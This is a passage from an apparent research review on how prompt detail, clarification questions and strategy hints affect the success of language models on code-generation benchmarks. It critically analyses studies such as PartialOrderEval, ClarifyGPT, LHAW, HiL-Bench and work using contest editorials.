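Rewording sometimes works. Among the steps that led to a pass, 28% added detail to an existing clue, 11% were trivial rewrites and 4% removed detail. Lucchetti and colleagues infer that rephrasing without a new clue succeeds less than half the time, but these percentages are shares of the successes and leave out the rephrasings that failed. They also report a success rate that counts failures. When prompts had fewer than half the clues, adding or removing detail led to a pass only 11% of the time.

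The feedback can mislead students about which edits matter. Nguyen and colleagues counted 107 cases in which a student submitted the same prompt more than once, and in 86 of them Codex wrote a substantially different function. In 104 other submissions, the student changed the prompt and got the same wrong program back. Students gave up on 340 tasks, 70 of them after Codex had kept repeating its code in this way. Babe and colleagues also found a prompt that had passed on the first attempt but led StarCoderBase to write at least seven functions with different behavior, so the pass was partly luck, which the student had no way of knowing.

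### Replacing one word with another

When Nguyen and colleagues asked the 120 students how they thought the system worked, 46 guessed that it looked for keywords. Some of them concluded that they needed to sound more like programmers. Babe and colleagues had found higher pass rates for prompts containing the words "return" and "list", which seemed to support this conclusion.

To test the idea, Lucchetti and colleagues took 953 first and last prompts from StudentEval and marked every reference to 12 programming concepts, such as lists, strings and loops. They then tried 65 substitutions, one at a time, leaving the rest of each prompt unchanged. One substitution changes "convert the input into integers" to "convert the input into whole numbers". They generated 200 programs from each prompt before and after a substitution, using the 8-billion and 70-billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama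 3.1.

Most of the effects were small or undetectable, and standard terms did not reliably improve weak prompts. Consistently using "return" or "list" brought no reliable gain with either model. Only 2 of the 130 comparisons showed a statistically reliable improvement, and chance would produce about three such improvements at the usual 5% threshold. The earlier correlation therefore probably arises because students who write "return" also tend to write better prompts in other ways.

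Replacing a familiar word can change the task when that word has a precise technical meaning. Changing "return" to "print" cut the smaller model's odds of passing by an estimated factor of about 18. A function that prints 15.44 without returning it gives the wrong result. Replacing "list" with "set" was also harmful, since a set is a different data type in Python.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the clue analysis because the researchers changed the wording themselves and held everything else fixed. Its scope is narrower, though, since replacing one term at a time can't show what happens when a prompt is confusing throughout. The paper's title covers both substance and style, but only the claim about style rests on an experiment. Testing the claim about substance requires deliberately adding or removing detail, as later controlled experiments do.

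### Copying, clarifying and commenting in other classes

By contrast, students who were given written task descriptions often copied from them and rarely added detail when they revised. *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* (Kazemitabaar, Ericson and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 1,666 requests to Codex from 33 beginners aged 10 to 17, who could also edit the code themselves. They copied all or part of the task description in 52% of their prompts. They repeated a prompt exactly in 109 cases, reworded one slightly in 55, and added meaningful detail in only 13.

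Copied prompts produced high-quality code 81% of the time, compared with 72% for rewordings that kept all the required details and 46% for rewordings that lost some. This fits the finding that information matters more than wording, although learners chose their own prompts and may have copied more often on some tasks than on others.

*Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches when Solving Natural Language Programming* (Pădurean, Blake and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 900 students in an introductory C programming course. The students saw each task as a picture and described it to GPT-4o mini in a chat, where they could add messages but couldn't edit the code. One student accurately described a function that adds up the even numbers in a list, and the model wrote correct code, but the code failed because the tests required the function to be named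 foo, which the student hadn't mentioned. A pass after that correction is not new evidence that the model can add even numbers.

Pădurean and colleagues checked 1,286 failed first prompts for missing elements. Depending on the task, between 63% and 94% omitted the type of value the function should return. The number of omissions barely correlated with the number of messages a student sent (−0.02 to 0.19). This doesn't contradict the clue analysis, because a single message can repair several omissions, and the list of elements included argument names, which the tests didn't require.

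The researchers also asked students how they had refined their prompts on a harder set of three tasks, and classified the answers of 174 students who had made mistakes. Students most often reported clarifying what they wanted or giving more detail, and many went back to the picture of the task. Of the reported strategies, only writing code in the prompt correlated significantly with the number of tasks solved. The correlation was only 0.20 and depended on twelve students.

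These results don't rule out a benefit from clarification. Students had to solve only one of the three tasks to get their marks, and some stopped there, so the number solved partly measures willingness to continue. Students also answered from memory about the session as a whole, so their answers can't show which edit preceded each passing solution.

In the same course a year later, students were allowed to edit the code. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, analyzed 2,636 sessions from 917 students. If a prompt produced a correct program, the software usually inserted a small bug before showing it. Students more often revised the prompt, for example by adding an edge case, when it had produced an incorrect program. After an inserted bug, they more often edited the code, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. But those programs were one small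 error away from correct, and a revised prompt that worked would usually bring another inserted bug, so this doesn't show that editing code is better in general.

*Commenting with Copilot* (Giacaman, Terragni and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise closer to the one in the experts' study of Copilot. Between 2023 and 2026, 1,161 students in a second-year Java course saw a picture of finished code and had to recreate its behavior by writing comments for Copilot. They could submit as often as they liked, and 99.3% of task submissions eventually passed.

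The researchers used a language model to classify the comments. It labeled 77% as "what" comments, which describe a result, and 21% as "how" comments, which describe a procedure. Of the instructions covering several steps, 94% were "how" comments. When students submitted again, they mostly kept their old comments. Over the first ten attempts, only 4.4% of the recorded comments were edited or rewritten versions of earlier ones. The true figure may be higher, since the records leave out revisions that students replaced before submitting.

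A large share of the comments were "what" comments, but these could have told Copilot the method as well as the task. Students were looking at the solution as they wrote, and the researchers classified each comment separately. By describing the result of each line in turn, a student could give Copilot the whole algorithm using only "what" comments.

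## Controlled experiments on clarification and detail

The studies of students can't separate the effect of a more detailed prompt from the skill of the student who wrote it. Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, isolated the effect of detail by giving models the same tasks described at many levels of detail. They wanted to know why models that do well on HumanEval do worse on ParEval, a benchmark of scientific computing tasks in C++. The models might lack specialist knowledge, or the descriptions might not be detailed enough.

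### From a bare function header to a full walkthrough

Their method, PartialOrderEval, gives each task 41 prompts that differ only in the description. The function header and any supporting code stay the same. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reads the original prompt and a correct solution. Its instructions are to describe the function step by step, in full detail, "as a hint for how to implement it".
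2. The researchers make sure that the description doesn't contain the complete solution verbatim. They then try it on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open code model with 14 billion parameters, and edit or regenerate descriptions that don't reach a pass@1 of 0.8.
3. A smaller model condenses the detailed description into seven summaries of at most 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 and 200 words.
4. Random sampling keeps 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the paragraphs, with four samples at each level, which makes 16 more versions.
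5. Another 16 versions each lack one continuous block of sentences. The block covers 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the text and starts at one of four positions.

These 39 versions lie between the detailed description and a prompt with no description. The order is only partial because some pairs, such as a 50-word summary and a text with half its paragraphs missing, have no natural ranking.

Zi and colleagues tested eight models, generating one program per prompt at temperature 0. The table shows pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on HumanEval and ParEval-OMP. ParEval-OMP is a set of 60 tasks that require OpenMP, a tool for dividing a computation among processor cores.

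| Description | HumanEval | ParEval-OMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.483 |
| Original | 0.866 | 0.667 |
| 200-word summary | 0.921 | 0.800 |
| Full detail | 0.860 | 0.967 |

On HumanEval, the score rose to 0.799 with 50-word summaries and 0.860 with 100-word summaries, the latter about the same as with the original description. On ParEval-OMP, the score rose more slowly, and even with 200-word summaries it was well below the score with full detail. The pattern was similar on the 60 ParEval tasks without parallel code, where the score was 0.800 with the original descriptions and 0.983 with full detail.

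In the first row, the model still had some information about the task. It solved 29 of the 60 parallel tasks from the header and supporting code alone, presumably because a function name like prefixSum already indicates what to do.

### Descriptions written from the answer

The prefixSum task was already clear, so the jump from 0.667 to 0.967 is weaker evidence than it seems that the original descriptions were too vague. The task is to compute the running totals of a list, and the description includes an example in which [1, 7, 4, 6, 6, 2] becomes [1, 8, 12, 18, 24, 26]. The 25-word summary omits the example and lists the steps of a parallel algorithm: divide the input into chunks, compute local sums, store the partial results and adjust them.

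Another task asks for an inverse Fourier transform, a standard operation in signal processing, and supplies a function for the forward transform. The method is to flip the sign of the imaginary parts, run the forward transform, flip the signs again and divide by the length of the list. The 10-word summary, "Use forward FFT with conjugation and scaling for inverse transform", is a strategy hint with almost no clarification. GPT-4.1 had read the solution, and in at least these two tasks even very short summaries include the method. The summaries along the curves therefore don't start with the task's requirements and add the method only as they get longer.

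The editing in step 2 is a second weakness. Zi and colleagues edited or regenerated 19 of the 60 detailed ParEval-OMP prompts, using the same 14B model that produced the scores in the table, and they don't report the score before these changes. If the model had failed all 19 tasks with the first drafts and passed the rest, it would have solved 41 of the 60, compared with 40 from the original descriptions. The true figure could be higher, because a task that missed the threshold could still pass sometimes. But much of the 0.30 gain may come from rewriting prompts until they worked, and Davis's objection to retrying only after failures applies here. The problem is smaller for the tasks without parallel code, where 6 of 60 prompts needed changes and the same assumption gives 54 solved tasks, compared with 48 from the original descriptions.

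Even when the prompt includes a detailed walkthrough, writing working parallel code is evidently hard for a small model. With 80% of the paragraphs, the 14B model scored 0.767 on ParEval-OMP, while a 1.5B model from the same family scored 0.429.

To find out which details mattered, the researchers had another language model label the contents of every summary. Longer summaries more often specified inputs, outputs and edge cases, and more often broke the solution into steps. In the abstract, the researchers call these the "key drivers" of improvement, but they all became more common as the summaries grew, so the curves can't show which of them helped. The researchers are more cautious in the body of the paper, where they propose removing one type of detail at a time as future work.

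### Clarification by question and answer

A model can also ask for clarification instead of receiving a longer description from the start. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, built a system that decides when to ask by comparing several of the model's own programs:

1. A language model writes some test inputs, and software alters them to produce many more.
2. The model generates several programs from the original description, and software runs them all on these inputs.
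3. If the outputs agree, the system treats the description as clear and returns one of the programs.
4. If they disagree, it groups the programs by behavior and shows the model one from each group. The model works out what the description leaves open and writes questions about it.
5. The system adds the questions and answers to the description, and the model writes the final program.

For "write a function to sort a list of elements", the system asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending.

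Disagreement between programs is an imperfect sign of ambiguity. On a clear but difficult task, a correct program and a faulty one will also give different outputs. And if every program for the second-largest task used the plain sort, their outputs would agree and the system wouldn't generate a question about repeated values.

Mu and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4 on 427 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, where task descriptions average under 15 words. The system classified 140 of the tasks as ambiguous and generated an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people with at least three years of Python experience answered the questions, three per task. Pass@1 rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. On MBPP-ET, which has the same tasks but about 100 tests for each instead of three, it rose from 51.5% to 60.2%. The model dates from 2023, and current models would score much higher without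 clarification.

The people answering the questions could see unit tests with the expected outputs. In further experiments, a language model played the user and also based its answers on the benchmark's tests. With these simulated users, GPT-4's average over four benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 75.8%. People answering questions about someone else's task need some source of this kind to find out what its author wanted. But the tests were not hidden tests, and an answer could pass on an expected output.

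The MBPP-ET result makes that less of a worry. The participants probably saw only the three original tests, in which case most of the MBPP-ET tests were new. The gain on MBPP-ET was 8.7 points, nearly as large as the 9.8 points on the original tests, and programs with special cases for three known inputs would not have produced it.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the answers themselves. ClarifyGPT's prompts included three worked examples of each stage, and without them the simulated version raised GPT-4's average by only 0.6 points. Mu and colleagues suggest that the model needs examples to write good questions. Another prompting method, with three examples but no questions, reached an average of 69.8%, which suggests that the examples alone did not produce most of the gain.

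### Making clear exercises unclear

The reverse experiment starts with a clear task and makes its description worse. In *ClarifyCoder*, Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) used ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete versions of the HumanEval tasks. One incomplete description asks for True if there are "two distinct elements in the list that" and then stops. The 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek Coder responded with a program that checks for repeated values.

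DeepSeek Coder's pass@1 was 73.6% on the original tasks and 42.0% on the altered ones. Models could respond with questions and receive answers before writing the final program, and DeepSeek Coder did so in 24% of cases, so its second score doesn't measure the effect of lost information alone. CodeQwen1.5 gives a cleaner comparison because it never responded with questions. Its score fell from 76.2% to 47.6%. Both models are old and small, so the size of the drop may differ for current ones.

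The results depended on how the task description was damaged. DeepSeek Coder passed 32% of the incomplete tasks, 48% of the ambiguous ones and 67% of the contradictory ones. A contradictory description may still contain the correct requirement, and a model that follows that requirement will pass. Wu and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the HumanEval tasks in training, which would help them fill the gaps from memory. If so, the experiment understates how much the missing information matters.

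They also trained DeepSeek Coder to ask questions more often. The main trained version, ClarifyCoder, asked questions in 57% of cases but passed only 35% of the altered tasks, fewer than the original model. It still passed 73% of the unaltered tasks, so the training had not damaged its coding. The loss was largest on the contradictory tasks, where the original model asked in 2% of cases and passed 67%, while the trained version asked in 49% and passed 36%. A small model thus did worse with a round of questions than by guessing, even though the experiment assumed that the questions were answered correctly.

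### Removing details from agents' tasks

In later experiments, researchers removed information from tasks for coding agents, which can look for missing facts in the surrounding files. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each is a real report of a bug or missing feature in an open-source Python project, and human reviewers had judged all of them clear enough. The researchers had GPT-4o summarize each report so that an agent would understand the general problem but couldn't solve it from the summary alone.

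The experiment had three conditions. The agent had the complete report in the Full condition and only the summary in the Hidden condition. In the Interaction condition, it had the summary and had to question a user simulated by GPT-4o, which had the complete report. All six models solved more tasks with Interaction than with Hidden, with relative gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 used the answers best, reaching 89% of its Full score, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own.

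Besides clarifications, the simulated user had the developers' discussion of the problem, which the Full condition also included, and a list of the files that needed changing. Finding those files is part of the task. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the tasks when it asked for file locations and 38% when it didn't. But it asked in only 9% of tasks, so file locations can't explain most of its gain.

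The summaries were also vaguer than most real requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that even real reports that reviewers had rejected as unclear contained more code snippets, error messages and other concrete details. The losses in the Hidden condition may therefore be larger than those a typical careless request would cause.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed much smaller pieces of information. A language model divided each task description into segments, labeled each as a goal, constraint, input or piece of context, and estimated how much its loss would matter. The researchers deleted one or two segments, then ran agents on the shortened description several times. They called a deletion outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded and the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably filled in the missing detail. They discarded deletions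 that had produced a different, valid task.

The final set has 285 altered tasks. The table covers the 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of changes to real software. The scores are pass@3. The agent could ask a simulated user questions, and the last column gives the share of trials in which it did.

| Model | Original task | Details removed | Removed, with option to ask | Trials with a question |
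|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

The 31 outcome-critical deletions provide the clearest evidence in this group that missing requirements can hide a model's ability. GPT-5.2 solved 72% of the original tasks, none of the altered ones, and 71% of the altered ones when it could ask questions. The score of zero may be partly a result of the experiment's design, since the researchers identified these deletions by repeated failure, but the recovery is not, because the simulated user answered only questions about the deleted segments.

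Even this design does not fully separate clarification from strategy. The constraint category includes required methods, such as a particular sorting order or algorithm, so some of the deleted segments may have told the agent how to do the task. But the agent gets back only what the original description contained, whereas PartialOrderEval gave the model new text written from a solution.

### Whether agents notice what is missing

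Three of the four models in the table rarely or never asked clarifying questions, and they gained little or nothing from the option. In the Ambig-SWE comparison of the three conditions, agents had to ask questions, and the prompt told them that the user had hidden details. Without such a prompt, the models almost never asked.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which agents received either the full report or the summary and could choose whether to ask questions. A model that always asked, or never did, would be right half the time. When the instructions mentioned questions neutrally, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 74% of the time. It failed to ask about 44% of the summaries and asked unnecessarily about 8% of the full reports. When the instructions called questions essential to success, its accuracy rose to 89%. Qwen 3 Coder solved the tasks about as well as Claude Sonnet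 4 but never asked under any instructions. Llama 3.1 70B asked about almost every report once the instructions encouraged questions, including more than 90% of the full ones.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, found the same weakness in newer models on harder tasks. Human experts altered each task to contain three to five gaps, ambiguities or contradictions, many of which an agent discovers only after starting work. With all the missing facts supplied, pass@3 on software tasks was 69.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 67.3% for GPT-5.4 and 84.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models had to decide what to ask, it was 9.4%, 1.3% and 5.3%, respectively.

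Those numbers are so low partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without the missing facts, and because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Gemini had the best detection rate on the software tasks and resolved 36% of the gaps. If it resolved each of four gaps independently with that probability, it would resolve all four in fewer than 2% of runs. The 36% is therefore a better guide than the pass rate to how often models notice that something is missing.

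Current models do better when the instructions require them to ask first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on paid jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Agents started with an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client, and then built the software without further help. They also took a separate test on what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on that test and delivered fully working software for 67% of the jobs. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% and 63%. Across nine models, the two scores correlated at 0.89. This could be because understanding the client leads to better software, or because stronger models are better at both. GPT-6 Astra understood most of the requirements but still failed a third of the jobs. A job counted as a failure if a single test failed, so even one misunderstood requirement could have been enough.

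### When more text stops helping

Extra text is useful when it clarifies something the model would otherwise get wrong, but many details don't do this. In the SWE-Bench Pro part of LHAW, 35 of the 100 deletions were benign. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every one of those tasks without the missing text, so restoring it could not have raised their scores.

A longer description can also produce worse results than a shorter one. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 151 of 164 tasks from the 200-word summaries and 141 from the full descriptions. Zi and colleagues suggest that very long prompts contain redundant material that hinders the model. That is plausible, but they generated only one program per prompt and report no margin of error. The decline didn't appear on ParEval, where full detail gave the best results, so 200 words is not a general limit.

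Completeness seems to matter more than length. The same model scored 0.799 on HumanEval with 50-word summaries but 0.747 with 80% of the paragraphs from the full description. Most of those longer texts presumably lacked a step. The sampling could also put the remaining paragraphs out of order. In the inverse Fourier example, the heading for the fourth step appears directly above the text of the first.

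Asking questions about a clear task can also make the resulting code worse. Mu and colleagues describe a task that ChatGPT solved from its original description. Another system, GPT-Engineer, asked three uninformative questions about it, added the answers to the prompt, and produced a wrong program. This is a single case, and GPT-Engineer might have produced a different program on another run.

Referring to a detail vaguely can be worse than omitting it. Pu and colleagues compared three ways of removing a detail from simulated office tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash. Deleting the detail gave a pass@3 of 29.6%, replacing it with a generic phrase gave 27.5%, and replacing it with a vague reference gave 19.2%. In one task, the original description specified the color code #87CEEB for the header cells of a spreadsheet. The vague version asked for "a specific shade of blue", which adds a requirement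 without the information needed to meet it. They found that such references often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions.

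## Controlled experiments on solution strategies

Programming-contest problems suit experiments on strategy hints because their statements usually define the required output precisely but leave the contestant to find the method. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 1,055 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark to study how much a weak model gains from a stronger model's explanation of the solution, and which features of the explanation matter.

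### Comments borrowed from a stronger model

The experiment has three steps:

1. One of three strong models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.1 Fast) solves a problem. Its instructions are to begin with 5 to 15 lines of comments on the approach, key observations, edge cases and efficiency.
2. Software tests the program, then discards the code and keeps the opening comments.
3. The software puts those comments at the start of a weaker model's answer, as if the weaker model had just written them. The weaker model continues from there and writes the code.

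The four weaker models were Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-8B, Seed-Coder-8B and CodeGeeX4-9B, all small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

In one problem, someone types a word and may hold down a single key for too long. The program must count the words the person could have meant. For "abbcccc" the answer is 5: the word as typed, one version with a single b, and three with fewer c's. On its own, Qwen3-8B multiplied the lengths of the runs of letters, which gives 1 × 2 × 4 = 8. Gemini's comments contained the right formula, which subtracts 1 from the length of each run, sums the results and adds 1. Qwen3-8B turned this into a single line of Python and passed. The formula is a strategy hint, but the comments also repeated the condition that at most one run can be too long, and that reminder alone might have been enough.

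The strong model's comments raised the weaker model's pass@1 by an average of 17.2 percentage points on problems that the strong model had solved. Gains across the 12 strong-weak pairings ranged from 8.3 to 25.9 points. Each condition allowed only one program per problem, at temperature 0, so extra attempts don't explain the gain.

In the baseline runs, the weaker models were also told to begin with comments, but had to write the comments themselves. The gain therefore measures how much better a stronger model's comments are than the weaker model's own. It also depends on knowing which comments to trust. Across all problems, including those the strong models failed, the average gain was about 14 points.

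The table shows pass@1 on the 757 problems that Gemini solved, with different versions of its comments.

| Model | No supplied comments | Correct comments | Lines shuffled | One step wrong | Comments for another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 71.3% | 85.2% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 70.8% | 67.4% | 48.2% | 19.6% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9% | 58.3% | 53.1% | 41.9% | 26.3% |
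| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4% | 52.3% | 45.4% | 28.4% | 8.5% |

### The paired test and the problem of difficulty

Each model attempted the same problems with and without supplied comments, so Pan and colleagues could compare the results problem by problem. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the problems where one program passed and the other failed. If the comments made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely. In a follow-up experiment on Java tasks, for example, correct comments turned 41 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. The researchers also used a stricter significance threshold to allow for the 60 tests in their main comparison. The gain from correct comments was reliable in all 12 pairings.

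Comments from failed solutions had no reliable effect in any of the 12 cases. Problem difficulty may explain this, because the strong models tended to fail on the harder problems. Without supplied comments, Qwen3-8B solved under 3% of the problems that Gemini failed, so bad comments could hardly lower its score, and even good ones might not have raised it. The result therefore doesn't establish that comments help only if they describe a correct solution. Pan and colleagues point this out, and base their conclusion on comparisons that use only problems the strong models solved.

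In the most informative of these comparisons, a language model introduced one error into each set of correct comments by replacing the algorithm or reversing an essential step, while keeping the length and confident tone. This changed an average of 2.3 of about 10 lines. The researchers checked 50 of the altered versions by hand. All four models' scores fell back to roughly their levels without supplied comments, and Qwen3-8B's fell 5.4 points below that. Since the problems were the same, difficulty can't explain the drop.

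Changes in style mattered much less. Paraphrasing the correct comments, or adding words like "maybe" and "probably", changed the scores of Qwen3-8B and Seed-Coder-8B by at most 1.4 points. Replacing specific details with vague ones lowered their scores by 7.0 and 5.3 points, respectively. Both losses were less than half of what the models had gained, so even a vague description of the right approach seems to have helped.

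The models also kept 68% of the gain when software shuffled the comment lines. Pan and colleagues infer that the lines work largely as separate hints rather than a step-by-step derivation. This inference may go a little too far, because some comments contained numbered steps. In the typing example, a model could have recovered the order from the numbers.

### Why irrelevant comments do damage

Comments written for a different problem lowered pass@1 by 20.8 points on average, and random text of the same length lowered it by 17.9. Most of the drop was on easy problems, which the weaker models could often solve unaided. When given comments that Gemini wrote for a different problem, Qwen3-8B lost 52 points on easy problems and 14.5 on hard ones.

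Misleading content explains only part of the drop, since random text lowers scores too, and it describes no solution. Supplied text also replaces the comments a model would have written itself, and some models seem to depend on those comments. Gemma 4 E4B lost 14.5 points when the instructions banned comments without supplying replacement text.

The position of the comments may also matter. They were in the model's output, whereas a programmer would normally add a hint to the task description. Models tend to write code that fits the comments above it, so comments in the output, right or wrong, could influence the code more than the same lines in the task description. Pan and colleagues didn't compare the two positions.

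The researchers repeated the main experiment on 61 C# and 130 Java tasks that require a class to work inside an existing software project. On Java, correct comments produced a reliable gain across the four models combined, but not for any single model. On C#, the models solved fewer than 12% of the tasks without help, so they had little existing ability for the comments to improve. In both languages, correct comments led to far better results than comments for another task.

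### Asking a model for better comments of its own

Unlike a strong model's comments, an instruction to write better comments contains no information about the particular problem, so any gain from it would have to come from the model's existing ability. Pan and colleagues tested ten prompt styles on 14 models, including the four weaker ones. One was the benchmark's ordinary prompt, three controlled the number of comments, three asked for explanations of what the code does, why, or both, and three set a format, such as putting all the reasoning at the top.

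Only one of the four weaker models, Qwen3-8B, had a reliable gain. Its score rose by 4.4 points when the instructions required two to five lines of comments before each major block of code, including an explanation of why the approach was correct. Correct comments from the stronger models had raised its score by 18.1 points on average, so Pan and colleagues conclude that prompting recovers at most 24% of that gain.

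That comparison mixes two sets of problems. The 4.4 points were measured on the whole benchmark, and the 18.1 points only on problems the strong models solved. On the whole benchmark, supplied comments helped Qwen3-8B by an average of 15.0 points, so the share would be 29%. Either way, most of the benefit disappeared when the model had to find the content itself.

The same instruction could help one model and harm another. Requiring all the reasoning at the top raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 6.2 points but lowered the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by 13.7. GPT-OSS-120B's score also fell by 13.9 points when it was asked to put its reasoning between the lines of code, but rose by 7.2 when it was asked for comments on both what the code does and why.

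The researchers also asked GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to write a detailed plan before the code, either in the same response or in a separate one that they then added to the prompt. The four changes in pass@1 ranged from −0.6 to +1.9 points, and none of the four was reliable. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) reports that GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini consistently did worse on coding tasks when told to reason step by step first. The paper suggests that these models already write code well from direct instructions, so an extra stage mainly creates more chances for error.

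These results do not prove that the weaker models lacked the ability to find the solutions. Each model had one attempt per prompt, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and longer reasoning or further training might have revealed more ability. But if rewording the prompt were enough to reveal a hidden ability, at least some of these prompts should have come closer to matching the effect of the supplied comments.

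### Finding an algorithm and implementing it

After a contest, the organizers usually publish an editorial that explains in ordinary language how to solve each problem. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) used editorials in *Idea First, Code Later* to separate the ability to find a correct and efficient algorithm from the ability to turn it into a working program.

They collected 83 problems from seven contests held between 2017 and 2025. Four were regional rounds or championships of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, and three were exams from a course at the National University of Singapore. Each problem came with its full official tests and a gold editorial, meaning one written by an expert who had set or tested the problem. The researchers ran 19 models in three conditions:

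- **Unaided.** The model gets the problem and writes a program in C++.
- **Own editorial.** The model first writes an editorial, then gets it back with the problem and writes the program.
- **Gold editorial.** The model gets the problem and the expert's editorial, and writes the program.

A model that fails unaided but passes with the gold editorial probably had trouble finding the algorithm. If it still fails with the editorial, the trouble is more likely in the implementation. The table shows pass@1 for some of the models.

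| Model | Unaided | Own editorial | Gold editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| Average of all 19 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

Gold editorials helped every model. When the models used editorials they had generated themselves, eight improved, ten got worse and one stayed the same. The small differences mean little, because the researchers generated one program per problem and condition. GPT-5's improvement from 67.5% to 68.7%, for example, is a difference of one solved problem.

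The instructions may have made the models' own editorials look less useful than they were. They required a model to follow the editorial "exactly", which is good advice if an expert wrote it, but this discouraged a model from correcting mistakes in its own plan while writing the code.

### What a gold editorial gives away

One of the exam problems shows how much of the solution an editorial can supply. Arts students (A) and computing students (C) sit in a row of seats grouped in pairs, and some seats are empty. A student may move only into an empty seat next to their own, so the order of the students never changes. The program must decide whether every computing student can end up sharing a pair with an arts student.

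The gold editorial introduces a quantity dp[i], the smallest number of pairs that can seat the first i students, and shows how to calculate it. It is the smaller of two values:

- dp[i−2] + 1, if students i−1 and i may share a pair;
- dp[i−1] + 1, if student i may sit alone.

Two computing students may not share a pair, and a computing student may not sit alone. If the final value is no larger than the number of pairs available, the answer is yes. The programmer no longer has to find the method, but still has to read the input, fill in the values, and work backwards to print an arrangement.

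DeepSeek R1's own editorial for this problem assumed that students could move freely, and R1's program failed the tests. One of the sample inputs has four pairs of seats and students in the order AAACCAC. If students could change places, three mixed pairs and one A alone would be valid. In the real problem, the last C has to sit with the A before it. This leaves the C before that A with only another C for a partner, so the answer is no.

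The gold editorial numbers the students in their fixed order, so it would have corrected the misreading as well as supplied the method. The gain from gold editorials therefore reflects more than the difficulty of finding algorithms.

An experienced competitive programmer reviewed this editorial and 21 others, written by R1 and GPT-5 for one exam. Of the 15 editorials with a correct algorithm, 12 led to programs that passed, and the other three led to programs that were too slow or crashed. None of the seven incorrect editorials led to a pass. This fits the finding, from corrupting one step in a set of comments, that models rarely recover from a wrong plan.

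### The DeepSeek R1 exception

Hadhoud and colleagues treat the score with gold editorials as an approximate upper limit, because any remaining errors should come from the implementation. DeepSeek R1's results don't fit this. It solved 24 of the 83 problems unaided, 36 with gold editorials and 38 with its own. The difference between 36 and 38 could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation on the easiest third of the problems, where R1 solved 16 of 26 unaided, 17 with gold editorials and 23 with its own. R1 therefore failed with the gold editorial on at least six problems that it could implement from its own.

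One likely reason is that gold editorials are short and assume familiarity with contest programming. For one problem, the expert left the faster solution as an exercise for the reader. The models' editorials were consistently longer and spelled out more steps, and the reviewer found one of R1's easier to follow than the official version. Writing its own editorial, rather than receiving the gold one, also gave R1 an extra round of reasoning before it wrote the program.

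Another experiment supports the first explanation. The researchers gave editorials by five strong models to three others, which only wrote the code. Each coding model did at least as well with any of these editorials as with its own, and in some pairings it did better than with a gold editorial. Clear instructions from another model can evidently be more useful than a correct but terse explanation from an expert.

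Some of the failures that remain with gold editorials have little to do with implementing an algorithm. Across all three conditions, 91 of the 4,731 responses contained no usable C++. In some of these the model declined to solve the problem, and in others it wrote the solution in Python.

### Hints from a tutor who knows the answer

A hint can be much smaller than an editorial. *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, solved 8.7% in a single attempt. The best automatic method raised this to 20.2% by showing the model similar solved problems and letting it revise its code after seeing sample test results.

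The researchers then picked 15 problems that neither GPT-4 nor the older GPT-3.5 had solved with any method. Thirteen were from the bronze division, the easiest of four. A human tutor who had the solutions discussed each problem with the model. The tutor could suggest general concepts or data structures, work through a sample input, or briefly indicate where the code went wrong, but could not give the correct algorithm, point to exact lines of code or explain the problem. The model could write up to five programs in a session, and the tutor could run only one of them. Each problem was attempted three times.

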